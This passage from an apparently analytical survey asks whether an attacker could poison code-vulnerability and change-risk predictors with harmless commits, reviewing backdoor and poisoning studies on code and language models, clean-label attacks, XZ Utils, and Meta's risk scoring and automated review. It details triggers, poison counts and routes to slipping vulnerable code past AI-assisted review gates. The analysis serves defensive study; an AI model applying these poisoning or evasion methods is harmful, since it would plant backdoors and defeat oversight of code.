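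Each poisoned function gets a trigger and the label "non-defective". The trigger can be a renamed variable or method, a constant rewritten as a sum, a statement that has no effect, or a snippet that a language model writes to fit the surrounding code. To measure success, the team takes all the test functions that the poisoned model calls defective, adds the trigger, and counts how many the model now calls non-defective:

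$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{functions that flip to non-defective}}{\text{functions the model called defective}}$$

The average over all three tasks was 98.3%. For defect detection alone the results were:

| Trigger | TextCNN | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed identifier | 100% | 99.80% |
| Rewritten constant | 94.27% | 94.13% |
| Statement without effect | 99.84% | 99.42% |
| Snippet from a language model | 89.38% | 98.25% |

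The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on functions without the trigger. TextCNN's accuracy was 60.21% without poisoning and between 59.59% and 60.14% with it, so a team that only checked accuracy would not notice the poisoning.

Those accuracies also affect what the success rates mean. A model that gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right flags many harmless functions and misses many vulnerable ones. The success rate covers every function the model flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it measures how often the trigger changes the model's prediction, not how many real bugs would get past a working detector.

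CodePoisoner's poisoned functions also have to meet fewer constraints than a commit would. They have to compile, but the team allows the trigger to change what a function does, since nobody runs the training data. When ten computer science students judged the poisoned functions, those with renamed identifiers scored almost as high for naturalness as clean ones (0.836 against 0.852). But the students had about 30 seconds per function and saw each one in isolation, not as a change to a project they maintain.

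Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, use triggers that are closer to code a maintainer might merge. Each trigger replaces a common way of writing something with a rare but equivalent one, such as a `while` loop where most programmers would use `for`. The team picks a trigger by how rarely the pattern occurs in large collections of public code and how quickly the model's error on examples with the trigger falls early in training. Both measures predicted whether an attack would succeed.

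The experiments covered five tasks, six programming languages and three models: CodeBERT, CodeT5 and StarCoder. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack's success rate was often above 93%, and performance on the main task fell by less than 1%.

Ye and colleagues list pull requests (proposals to merge commits) to popular projects as a way to deliver the poison. The rewritten code behaves as before, so such a commit could be clean in every sense. But in their formal description, the attacker changes both the input *x* and the label *y*, and a pull request can change only *x*. The victim's labelling process decides *y*, so the attacker can't label a function with a known defect "non-defective". The 93% success rate is for an attack that changes both *x* and *y*.

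### How much the false labels matter

A small calculation with invented numbers suggests that the false labels do most of the work. Take a model that adds up weights into a sum *z* and turns it into a risk score with the logistic function:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose ordinary code has *z* = −1, a risk score of 27%. A visible flaw adds 3, so flawed code has *z* = 2 and a score of 88%. The trigger has a weight *w*, which starts at 0. Training has to push *w* below −2 to bring the score of flawed code with the trigger below 50%.

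In each training step, an example changes *w* in proportion to the model's error on it:

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,(\sigma(z)-y)$$

Here *y* is 1 for vulnerable and 0 for clean, and *η* sets the step size. A flawed function with the trigger and the false label "clean" pushes *w* down with a force of 0.88 at the start, and still 0.5 when *w* reaches −2. A harmless function with the trigger and the true label "clean" pushes with a force of 0.27 at the start, and only 0.05 when *w* reaches −2, because its *z* is then −3.

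Near the end, one mislabelled example has as much effect as ten correctly labelled ones, because the model already rates harmless code as safe and learns little from more of it. The calculation holds all other weights fixed, and real networks are more complicated, but the basic difference should remain. The model learns from false labels that the trigger outweighs a flaw, but learns from true labels only that the trigger appears with harmless code.

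When an attacker plants several hidden bugs over time, the labels really are false. If the bugs all shared a rare style, they would work much like these backdoors. But the experiments used hundreds of poisoned examples, and hiding hundreds of vulnerabilities in one project is harder than hiding one.

### Vulnerability detectors as the victim

González-Manzano and Garcia-Alfaro (2025), in *On the Resilience of Traditional AI Algorithms Toward Poisoning Attacks*, attacked vulnerability detectors that are more like the predictors of Perl and colleagues and of Yim. These detectors compute simple features of the code and feed them to traditional algorithms, including support vector machines. The attacks flip labels, rename functions and add dead code, and were tested on C#, C/C++ and PHP.

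Detection suffers most once more than 20% of the data are false, ten times the share that CodePoisoner needed. The two results don't conflict. CodePoisoner only had to teach the model one exception, and its success rate covers only inputs that contain the trigger. González-Manzano and Garcia-Alfaro measure the damage to vulnerability detection in general, and a model can train on many wrong examples before its overall performance collapses.

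The 20% figure mainly means that a contributor will not ruin a large project's predictor just by submitting many clean commits. In the Linux training set of Nguyen and colleagues, an attacker would have to add about 200,000 commits to make up a fifth of the enlarged set, and those commits would have to be false examples, not clean ones.

Detection of some of the most frequent types of weakness changed at poisoning rates below 20%. The damage is uneven, so the average over all vulnerabilities can look fine when the detector has already got worse at one type. This matters because an attacker who plans to introduce one particular bug cares only about how well the detector finds that type.

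The study also ranks algorithms by how well they withstood noise across the whole dataset. *K*-nearest neighbours and support vector machines did best in C# and C/C++, and a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) did best in PHP. This resilience is little evidence that they would also resist a targeted attack. *K*-nearest neighbours classifies a new example by a vote among the *k* most similar training examples. With *k* = 5, three clean examples very close to the planned commit would win the vote, however large the training set, and accuracy on everything else would hardly change.

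### Code generators

Much of the recent work concerns models that write code, which are less relevant here because they have no risk score to lower. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes how Schuster and colleagues poisoned two code-completion models to recommend an insecure encryption mode. The backdoor was not well hidden, because it activated whenever a programmer used an encryption function.

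*Poison with Style* uses the programmer's formatting style as the trigger, so the attacker never has to change the input. The best result was 95%, for a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to leave out proper input checks. The attacker fine-tunes an open model on tens of thousands of prepared examples and then publishes it for others to download. This attacker controls the training completely and so does not need clean commits.

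According to the same work, 68% of the top 100 Python repositories on GitHub enforce a code style on pull requests, often with tools that reformat the code automatically. An unusual style therefore won't survive in many projects. Ye and colleagues anticipated this and chose patterns that formatters don't change, so style rules remove only some triggers.

### Does the number or the share matter?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that a larger training set protects a language model because each poisoned sample is a smaller part of it. A long project history might seem to protect a vulnerability predictor from a few poisoned commits for the same reason. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

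The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document consisted of normal text, a trigger phrase and random tokens. If the backdoor works, the model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

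The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number needed stayed about the same even though its share of the training tokens fell by a factor of more than 20.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when developers adjust a trained model with a smaller dataset. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate.

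If this applied to vulnerability predictors, it would change the estimate a lot. CodePoisoner's 2% would mean about 16,000 commits in the Linux training set, while a busy contributor could submit its absolute number, 437. Li, Li and colleagues varied the share between 1% and 3% but not the amount of clean data, so their experiments don't show whether the estimate should use the percentage or the absolute number.

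There is good reason to doubt that the constant number holds for clean commits, though. A trigger phrase that nobody else uses appears only in the poisoned documents, so adding clean text never contradicts what the model has learned about it. In terms of the decision tree from the previous section, the trigger gives the attacker a leaf that no one else's examples enter, however large the dataset becomes.

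Clean commits without a trigger fall in the same decision-tree leaf as other developers' commits, so if that leaf grows as the project grows, the attacker needs more commits. The number needed depends on how many examples are near the target, not on the size of the whole dataset, and it isn't a universal constant. Targeting a rarely changed component is most similar to using a trigger, because few other commits fall near it.

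Souly and colleagues also trained some poisoned models further on clean data only. A backdoor that made the model switch from English to German faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. The effect of an attacker's commits might fade in a similar way if a predictor keeps updating the same model. A predictor retrained from scratch on the full history would train on those commits every time, so their effect would not fade this way.

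The results cover only a narrow set of behaviours, all tied to a trigger. The team did not test whether the backdoors from the first training stage survive the later stages that a commercial model goes through.

### Correct labels and no trigger

*Poison Frogs*, the experiment with innocuous-looking images, drops both the false labels and the trigger. Shafahi and colleagues choose one test image in advance, the target *t*, and want the retrained model to put it in the wrong class. They take a base image *b* from that class and alter it slightly, by solving

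$$p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

The function *f* gives the network's internal description of an image just before the final decision. The first term pulls the poison *p*'s description towards the target's. The second term keeps the poison looking like the base image, so that a human gives it the base image's label, and *β* sets the balance between the two terms. A model trained on the poison has to move its boundary to classify the poison correctly, and this also puts the target, which has almost the same description, on the wrong side.

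How well the attack works depends on how much of the network the victim retrains. In one experiment, the victim kept a pre-trained network fixed and trained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 images of each. A single poisoned image was enough for each of the 1,099 targets the team tried, and accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one.

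When the victim retrained all the layers of a smaller network, a single poison failed. Retraining changed the early layers so that the network no longer represented the poison and the target similarly, and it classified the target correctly again. The team then needed about 50 poisons, made from different base images, each with a copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. With these, about 60% of the attacks on bird pictures succeeded.

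The failed attempt is the more instructive result for clean commits. A fully retrained neural network tends to learn any usable difference between the poison and the target, much as a tree can add a new split that separates the added commits from the later one. Vulnerability predictors of the kind Yim describes are fully retrained each month. The 50-poison result indicates that overcoming this tendency takes varied harmless examples that all share something with the target.

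The choice of target also mattered. The attack worked 53% of the time against randomly chosen airplane pictures and 70% of the time against the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. An attacker who submits commits could likewise target a component where the predictor has low confidence, but would need a way to find one.

Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can adjust every pixel, and neither assumption carries over easily to code. Later work relaxed the first. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes poisons that also work on networks the attacker has never seen, and *MetaPoison* (2020) succeeds against networks that the victim trains from scratch. Both attacks still rely on small, calculated changes to images.

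An attacker can't adjust pixels in a commit as in an image, but may not need to for some predictors. If the features are a few dozen counts and categories, such as the number of added lines, the directory and the author, a harmless commit can match the planned vulnerable one on most of them without any optimisation. Even the text of the two commits can be similar, because a vulnerability can consist of a single missing check. This makes a collision in feature space easier to produce than with images. The model would have to use the missing check to tell the commits apart, but counts don't capture that kind of detail. Whether the later commit gets a lower score would still depend on how many other commits have similar features.

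### Records that outsiders can change

The StingRay attack, introduced in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), most closely matches a contributor's position. It is designed for an attacker who can't choose labels, has to keep each poisoned example inconspicuous, and must not spoil the model's general performance.

StingRay starts from training examples that already have the label the attacker wants and resemble the target. It copies some of the target's features onto them and throws out any altered example that would noticeably harm the model. It then retrains a model of its own to see whether the target now gets the wrong label. If not, it alters more examples, up to a fixed limit.

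One of the four victim models predicts which known vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. It is a linear support vector machine whose 72 features come from vulnerability databases and Twitter posts about each vulnerability. The dataset has 4,140 vulnerabilities, 268 of which have a public exploit. The attacker has an unpublished exploit for a vulnerability and wants the predictor to rate it as unlikely to be exploited.

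This attacker can only post tweets. They can't add vulnerabilities to the database or change the labels, which depend on whether an exploit exists. So they tweet about similar vulnerabilities without known exploits, using the words that people typically use about the target. The model gradually learns from these correctly labeled examples that the words don't signal an exploit.

Only 6% of 1,932 simulated poisoning attacks succeeded, although Suciu and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model and the data. The attacker could alter at most 20 vulnerabilities, or about 0.8% of the training set. The team attributes the low success rate to the features the attacker could not change. If the database holds no other vulnerability similar to the target in product or category, the attacker has to compensate for those differences through the tweets, and reaches the limit before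 doing so.

A contributor is in much the same situation with a file-level predictor, because extra commits only change the feature values of existing files. The contributor can raise a file's commit count but can't remove past vulnerabilities or developers from its history.

Another victim model uses a random forest, as Yim's framework does, and much of its input is also a record of past events. It predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, from signs such as how often their computers have appeared on blacklists. The attacker makes unbreached organisations look worse, so that the model learns to give a bad record less weight. The attack's success rate depended almost entirely on how many features the attacker could influence. It was 63% in one scenario and 5% in another where the attacker could change fewer of the time-series features.

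The breach attack suggests another way to get around churn, besides improving the target's own record. If a predictor treats many past changes as a warning sign, an attacker could make many harmless changes to other files so that heavy churn looks normal. This would probably not be worth the effort. The attacker would have to work on many files to weaken a pattern that the whole project's history supports, and StingRay's attacker could alter records with much less effort than a contributor needs to write useful commits.

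Attackers do better when they can add new examples. StingRay attacked a detector of malicious Android apps by adding at most 425 harmless apps (0.5% of the training set) that shared about ten features with the target. Half of the 1,717 attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 32% when the attacker could change only the features in an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The manifest supplies about 40% of all features.

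Suciu and colleagues also tested whether an outside authority would label such poison "benign". They built thousands of altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many virus scanners. Of those made from apps that VirusTotal classified as harmless, 89% kept the benign label. Harmless commits should be labeled "clean" at least as often, since that is their default label.

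Knowing the features mattered even more than controlling them. An attacker who knew 20% of the malware detector's features expected 79% of the attacks to work, based on their own copy of the model, but only 3% did. An attacker who knew 60% of the features expected 77% to work, but only 12% did. Someone who builds their own copy of a vulnerability predictor from a public repository could be misled just as badly if they guess wrong about which history features the real one uses.

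A contributor who faces a change-level predictor is between the exploit and malware cases. They can add examples, like the malware attacker, but like the Twitter user they can't rewrite the rest of the record. The models, features and limits differ too much to infer a likely success rate of between 6% and 50% for the contributor, but the result still depends heavily on how many of the relevant features the attacker can change.

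### Poisoning over several rounds of retraining

Nearly all the experiments so far train a model on one fixed dataset, but a vulnerability predictor retrains as its project's history grows. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector of unusual network traffic that also retrains as new data arrives. It learns what normal traffic looks like from recent measurements, without labels, and flags large deviations.

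The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. It treats variation along those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic lies outside them. An attacker who plans to flood a certain route can therefore send meaningless extra traffic along it beforehand. The next retraining then adds variation on that route to the detector's model of normal traffic.

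The detector missed 4% of attacks without poisoning and 24% after the attacker had added 10% on average to the traffic on the affected links. In the "boiling frog" version, which needs much less extra traffic, the attacker raises the amount gradually over several weeks. An increase of 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of getting past the detector.

This is the closest match to clean commits in its timing. The preparation is harmless, takes place where the attack will later happen, and works because the defender retrains on whatever data has arrived. The slow build-up also makes sense for a contributor, since twenty commits over six months attract less attention than twenty in a week.

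A vulnerability predictor, however, is quite different from a detector that only learns what is normal. Such a detector will accept more activity on a route as soon as there is more activity on it, whereas a vulnerability predictor compares clean commits with vulnerability-introducing ones, and many predictors count activity as a warning sign. The extra traffic also differs from the later flood only in amount, so a detector that learns to accept one partly accepts the other. Harmless and buggy commits differ in content, which a predictor can use to tell them apart if its features capture it.

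If the detector trains only on the most recent week, a gradual increase shifts its baseline each time it retrains, but a predictor that trains on a project's full history doesn't shift in this way.

### Which assumptions fit a commit history

The experiments line up as follows on the points where clean commits give the attacker least freedom:

| Experiment | Labels on the poison | Trigger needed in the later input | What the attacker changes |
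|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues (CodePoisoner) | False | Yes | Code and labels |
| Ye and colleagues | False | Yes | Coding style and labels |
| Souly and colleagues | The attacker writes the wanted output | Yes | Adds documents |
| Shafahi and colleagues | True | No | Adds optimised images |
| Suciu and colleagues, exploit predictor | True | No | Some features of existing records |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | None | No | Amount of traffic on chosen links |
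| Clean commits | True | No | Adds ordinary examples and changes history features |

An attacker could use a trigger with commits by writing both the harmless commits and the buggy one in the same rare style. Shafahi and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that the attacker has no control over the target image, so a contributor is in a stronger position in this one respect. But a trigger that appears only on correctly labelled, harmless code has the weak effect calculated above, and the code experiments, which had success rates above 90%, didn't test such a trigger.

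Knowing the target in advance is harder with commits than with images. An image's pixels stay the same while the model is retrained, but a planned commit's history features can change before it is submitted. If another developer fixes an old vulnerability in the file, or a tracing run assigns new ones to it, the commit's features will differ from those the attacker prepared for.

In these experiments, a success rate of 60% means that 60% of many simulated attacks worked, each on a freshly poisoned model that the researchers could discard afterwards. This differs from what a single attacker would want to know, because a contributor gets only one project, one history and perhaps one bug. They can't reset the repository after a failed attempt, and the commits they made to prepare for it stay in the record for anyone to see.

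The attacks on code also don't test poisoning through a project's history. CodePoisoner and the style-based backdoors target models that take only code as input, without data on who wrote it, how often the file has changed or which bugs it had before. The evidence that someone can mislead a model through its records comes from Twitter posts, blacklists and network traffic. To measure a success rate against a predictor with history features, an experimenter would have to replay a real project's commits in order, insert the harmless ones at their proper dates, and recompute every later feature value.

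## Whether the attack would work against a real project

Suppose an attacker prepares a component with clean commits and then submits a commit with a hidden vulnerability. The preparation helps only if five things are true of the same project:

1. An outsider can get enough clean commits merged into the chosen component.
2. The predictor uses those commits, either as history features or as training data.
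3. The commits carry the later change's risk score past the threshold, despite all the other features.
4. People look less closely at changes with a low risk score.
5. Without the clean commits, the predictor would have flagged the bug.

The attack relies on outsiders being able to get commits merged and on people skipping review of low-scored changes. The evidence for the first comes from open-source projects, while the evidence for the second comes mainly from one large company.

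### Getting enough clean commits merged

The best-known case of an attacker earning trust through useful commits is XZ Utils, a file compression library included in Linux distributions such as Debian and Red Hat. The attacker began with harmless commits. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) recounts the pressure campaign and years of building trust that followed before the attacker, by then a maintainer, added a backdoor. The backdoor would have let intruders into systems that ran the affected versions, but another developer found it by accident in March 2024, before those versions had spread widely.

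The XZ Utils attack shows that someone will do years of useful work to plant one flaw. But the attacker deceived people, not a vulnerability predictor. Once they became a maintainer, they could add changes themselves, so a low risk score would have helped them little.

A predictor would probably have missed much of this backdoor anyway. Part of it was in the release archive, the packaged source code that distributions download, but not in the Git repository. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker altered the build scripts to insert the backdoor into the compiled library. A predictor that kept only commits to C and C++ files, as Nguyen and colleagues do, would never score a commit that changes only build scripts.

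Both accounts of XZ Utils come from meetings held by the Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2), a group of US university researchers. It invites ten to twenty practitioners at a time to speak without being named. Participants discussed malicious commits at four of these meetings in 2024 and 2025. The reports record opinions rather than measurements, but the participants deal with this problem at work.

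Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2025) report in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* that nobody at the September 2024 meeting could name a good way to detect malicious commits. The participants rely on human review, which they consider error-prone. Requiring a second reviewer doesn't work for most open-source packages, because they have only one or two active maintainers. At the July 2025 government meeting, one participant claimed that nobody really reviews open-source code.

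Clean commits should be even easier to merge than malicious ones, since a careful reviewer would find nothing wrong with them. The pattern across commits is more likely to expose the attacker. A participant in March 2025 argued that a single commit reveals little about a user's intent, and that their full commit history reveals more. By September 2025, participants were suggesting signals such as unusual commit times and unexpected patterns of file changes. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes these signals as hints for reviewers. They could expose a careless attacker, but a patient one would do useful work at ordinary hours and leave a record much like a good volunteer's.

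How many commits are enough depends on what they have to outweigh. If *n* new commits join *N* existing ones, their share is

$$s=\frac{n}{N+n}$$

An outsider could easily contribute most of the commits to one neglected file, but not to the whole Linux kernel. Nguyen and colleagues kept 993,704 kernel commits after filtering, and twenty more would make up 0.002% of the total. In FFmpeg, with 88,178 commits, twenty more would make up 0.02%. But a quiet file might have only ten commits, and twenty more would then make up two-thirds of its history.

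The attacker's share of a file's history matters for features that describe the file. But a retrained model compares the later commit with similar commits from anywhere in the project, so writing most of one file's history doesn't guarantee much influence over its prediction. An attacker who chooses a quiet file also needs a believable reason to make twenty commits to code that nobody has touched for years. And if the file has no known vulnerabilities, its record may already look good, leaving little to improve.

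### Whether the predictor uses them

Five of the eight models that Nguyen and colleagues compared use history features. Their list of 14 standard features for change-level models includes six history features: how many developers have changed the files, how long ago the last change was, how many past changes there were, and the author's experience overall, recently and within the subsystem.

Unlike Yim's formula, these six features don't measure whether past changes were clean. Twenty clean commits would increase their author's experience, especially within the subsystem, but they would also increase the files' churn, which may raise the risk score.

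An attacker also can't tell from a published feature list which features a working system uses. The replicated version of VCCFinder has nine expert-chosen features. One counts *future* changes to the edited files, and another counts how many people will make those changes. Researchers can compute these from an old repository, but nobody knows them when a change arrives, so a live system would have to leave them out.

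The best-documented live system is Meta's diff risk score ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed code change). It predicts whether a change will cause a production incident, such as an outage, rather than whether it contains a vulnerability. It is still the closest system in industry to a vulnerability predictor, and its inputs have changed in a way that affects whether the attack would work.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the production model in 2024 as a logistic regression with around a dozen features, including the developer's experience with the edited code and whether earlier changes to the same files had caused incidents. The team saw it as a weakness that the model could flag a change that only added comments, because earlier changes to that file had caused incidents. They therefore tested language models that read the change's title,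 test plan and code. When each model flagged the riskiest 5% of changes, the best language model caught 1.4 times as many incident-causing changes as the regression.

Meta's more recent work uses that language model, according to *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues. Meta (2025) still lists "metadata" among the inputs, so some history may remain. But an attacker gains much less from improving a file's record when the model relies mostly on the change itself. An attack through retraining remains possible in principle, because developers fine-tune the model on past changes that did or did not cause incidents.

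Other recent tools also focus on the change. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) studies deployments at Amazon Prime Video. *DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) offers an open-source tool that combines commit messages, edits and change metrics. These are too few to establish an industry trend, but an attacker shouldn't assume that a modern predictor counts clean commits.

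### Moving the score past the threshold

Nobody has measured how far clean commits move a vulnerability predictor's risk score, so this is the least supported of the five premises. Like the attackers in the Twitter and breach experiments, a contributor can change only some of the relevant features, and some of those changes may backfire.

One recently published formula makes the problem very clear. *Assay* (2026), a proposal for deciding how much checking a change needs, gives each module *m* a risk score:

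$$r(m)=\tfrac12\min\!\left(1,\frac{\text{commits in the last 90 days}}{20}\right)+\tfrac12\min\!\left(1,\frac{\text{fan-in}}{10}\right)$$

A module's fan-in is the number of other modules that depend on it. A module with a fan-in of 4 and no recent commits scores 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. Twenty clean commits within 90 days raise the score to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and higher scores can lead to a requirement for adversarial review or a person's approval. If the attacker then waits 90 days, the score falls back to 0.2, the same as if the commits had never been made.

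*Assay* is a research proposal, and it claims only that its rules are explicit and consistent in direction, and that they take little compute. It doesn't show how companies calculate risk. But under any formula of this kind, no number of clean commits can lower the score.

Whether the attack works also depends on the kind of threshold. Meta uses percentile thresholds. At "P20", only the safest 20% of changes qualify for lighter treatment. If an attacker's clean commits lowered every change's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and no additional changes would qualify. The clean commits have to make the attacker's later change rank as safer relative to other changes.

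Suppose the later change ranks 300th safest out of 1,000. At P20, it has to overtake 100 others. At P5, it has to overtake 250, and at P50 it qualifies without any preparation. So clean commits are useful only when the later change would otherwise miss the threshold by a fairly small margin.

An attacker could also write the vulnerable commit differently, which takes less work than preparing with clean commits. LAPredict uses only the number of added lines, so shortening the vulnerable commit might lower its score, but months of harmless commits elsewhere in the file wouldn't change that number. Preparing with clean commits makes more sense the more weight a model gives to features that the attacker can't change at the last minute, such as a file's history or an author's experience.

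### Whether a low score means less review

A team can use risk scores to add review for high-scoring changes or to remove it for low-scoring ones. A lower score helps an attacker in both cases, but much more in the second, because the vulnerable change may then be merged without anyone reading it.

Meta first used its score to decide what could merge during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it had previously stopped most changes. Changes above the threshold had to wait or go through escalation. During one major event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a full freeze would have blocked. At that point, a low score let a change merge during the freeze but didn't replace normal review.

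Meta also uses the score to add scrutiny. Paraspatki and colleagues ran a randomised trial on over 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. In the treatment group, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without the right approval. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason. Reviewers commented more, and the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%. This is good evidence that the score affects what reviewers do. The other 95% of changes still went through the usual review process.

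A newer system, RADAR, removes human review from some low-risk changes. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that it had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Meta built RADAR because AI tools were producing code faster than people could review it. Changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

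RADAR checks most changes in three stages:

- Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as anything open-source or subject to financial controls.
- The diff risk score must be below a threshold. The default for human authors is P5, so only the safest 5% of changes qualify.
- A language model reads the change and must be confident that every part of it is safe. If it detects a problem, such as a security vulnerability, the change goes to a person.

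If a human author's change passes, the author can merge it at once and have someone review it later. If the change also passes a stricter second check, it may not need the later review either.

This is the strongest evidence that people give low-scored changes less scrutiny, since some of those changes get none. But the score is only one of several checks. For changes by bots, one part of Meta relies on the language model instead, and sets the score threshold so loosely that lowering a change's risk score would have practically no effect.

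RADAR also has rules that directly reward a clean record. Meta's tool for AI-written changes works from "runbooks", prepared instructions for one type of edit. For its changes to merge without human review, a runbook needs 60 days without a production incident, few reversals, few rejections and a minimum number of merged changes. Runbooks with strong safety records can get a threshold of P50 instead of P20. RADAR can therefore block an edit from a runbook with a history of reversals while allowing an identical edit from another runbook.

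These rules do what the clean-commit attack would need a predictor to do, without any machine learning. They also share the predictor's weakness, because a hidden vulnerability causes no incident or reversal until someone finds it, and the runbook's record stays clean until then.

Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But RADAR selects the easy changes, so one would expect a lower rate even if its review added nothing. The figure is also weak evidence about security, because a vulnerability can remain in production for years without causing an outage.

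Few other public accounts exist. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an anonymous large company that replaced holiday code freezes with more flexible risk management. This company may not be an independent example, since it also calls its changes "diffs" and its history closely resembles Meta's.

The larger obstacle to the attack is that outsiders can't reach RADAR, the system where low scores have been shown to reduce review. RADAR excludes open-source code. It also requires human authors to be in an on-call rotation and to have either a suitable job or more than ten committed changes in the past year. A malicious employee or someone who had taken over an employee's account could meet those conditions, but a volunteer with a new email address could not.

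Open-source projects, where a volunteer can contribute, often lack change-risk scoring that they can deploy, which is why Sayedsalehi and colleagues built their tool. If the participant who said that nobody reviews open-source code was even partly right, a low risk score can't reduce scrutiny much further.

Android accepts outside contributions and could also use a vulnerability predictor, since Yim designed one for it. But Yim's bot only adds a security reviewer to changes with high scores, and the rest still go through ordinary review. An attacker who lowered a change's score would avoid the security reviewer but still face ordinary review.

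### Whether the predictor would have caught the bug

An attacker gains nothing from months of clean commits if the predictor would have missed the vulnerability anyway. In Yim's monthly test, the predictor had about 80% recall and 98% precision, which suggests it is worth deceiving, but the test relied on the assumption that everyone learns of a vulnerability as soon as it merges. Nguyen and colleagues tested seven models on the Linux kernel and eight on FFmpeg, and reached a much bleaker conclusion.

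The researchers first tested the models only on commits that introduced or fixed vulnerabilities, as earlier studies had. They then added all the ordinary commits, which brought the dataset to more than a million, and split it by date so that the models were trained on older commits and tested on newer ones.

Their main measure is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Lowering a model's threshold usually finds more vulnerable commits (higher recall) but raises more false alarms (lower precision). Plotting precision *P* against recall *R* for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is

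$$\text{PR-AUC}=\int_0^1 P(R)\,dR$$

A perfect model gets 1. A model that assigns scores at random gets roughly the proportion of commits in the data that are vulnerable, because that proportion of its warnings would be right by chance.

| Test data | Average PR-AUC | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, introducing and fixing commits only | 0.805 | about 0.35 to 0.53 |
| Linux, all commits | 0.016 | about 0.006 |
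| FFmpeg, introducing and fixing commits only | 0.833 | about 0.35 to 0.53 |
| FFmpeg, all commits | 0.091 | about 0.025 |

The PR-AUC figures for all commits come from models that also trained on ordinary commits. The last column is calculated from the paper's commit counts, and its range is wide because the paper's test-set counts and stated ratios disagree. On the complete Linux data, a PR-AUC of 0.016 means that about one warning in 60 is right, averaged over all levels of recall. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the existing models are unlikely to be ready for practical use.

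Part of the fall in PR-AUC from 0.805 to 0.016 occurs because vulnerable commits are far rarer in the complete data. Even a model that was just as good at telling vulnerable commits from safe ones would have a much lower PR-AUC there. ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable commit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how rare vulnerable commits are. On Linux it fell from 0.853 to 0.641, where 0.5 is chance, so the models did get worse, but not by the 98% that PR-AUC fell.

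The models also varied widely around this average. Two deep-learning models were no better than chance on Linux, while the best model, SimCom, reached a PR-AUC of 0.031, about five times the random level. The true precision may also be somewhat higher than measured, because the test commits are the newest and many kernel vulnerabilities take years to find. Some commits counted as false alarms could contain vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

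Balancing the training data by random undersampling raised the average PR-AUC on Linux to 0.062. DeepJIT did best, at 0.160, though its yes-or-no predictions at the default threshold stayed very poor. Undersampling also makes the attack harder, because it discards most of the safe commits. The Linux training set has about 230 safe commits for every vulnerable one, so if an attacker had added twenty clean commits, the chance that any stayed in the training data would be about one in twelve. DeepJIT uses no history features either, so clean commits would hardly affect the model with the highest PR-AUC on Linux.

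Meta's figures also make it unclear how much an attacker would gain from poisoning the model. Its regression caught 18.7% of incident-causing changes when it flagged the riskiest 5% of all changes, and the best language model caught 1.4 times as many, or about 26%. Even the best model therefore missed nearly three-quarters of them without anyone trying to deceive it. Vulnerabilities might be easier or harder to predict than incidents, but an attacker would have to expect a good chance of their bug going unflagged even without poisoning.

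These results have two possible interpretations. One is that an attacker would gain little by poisoning a weak predictor to lower the risk score, because it would probably have missed the bug anyway. The other is that a weak predictor is already unsafe if people trust it, since a team that stops reading low-scored changes will merge vulnerable ones whether or not anyone has poisoned the model.

The right reading depends on how the team uses the score. If the team only adds reviewers to high-scored changes, a missed bug still gets the ordinary review, and the first reading is about right. If a low score replaces review, the second reading is more worrying, and preventing poisoning would not make the practice safe. Better predictors would make the attack more useful, because a team would have more reason to trust low scores and more of an attacker's bugs would need poisoning to get a low score.

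## Robustness tests that rewrite the code

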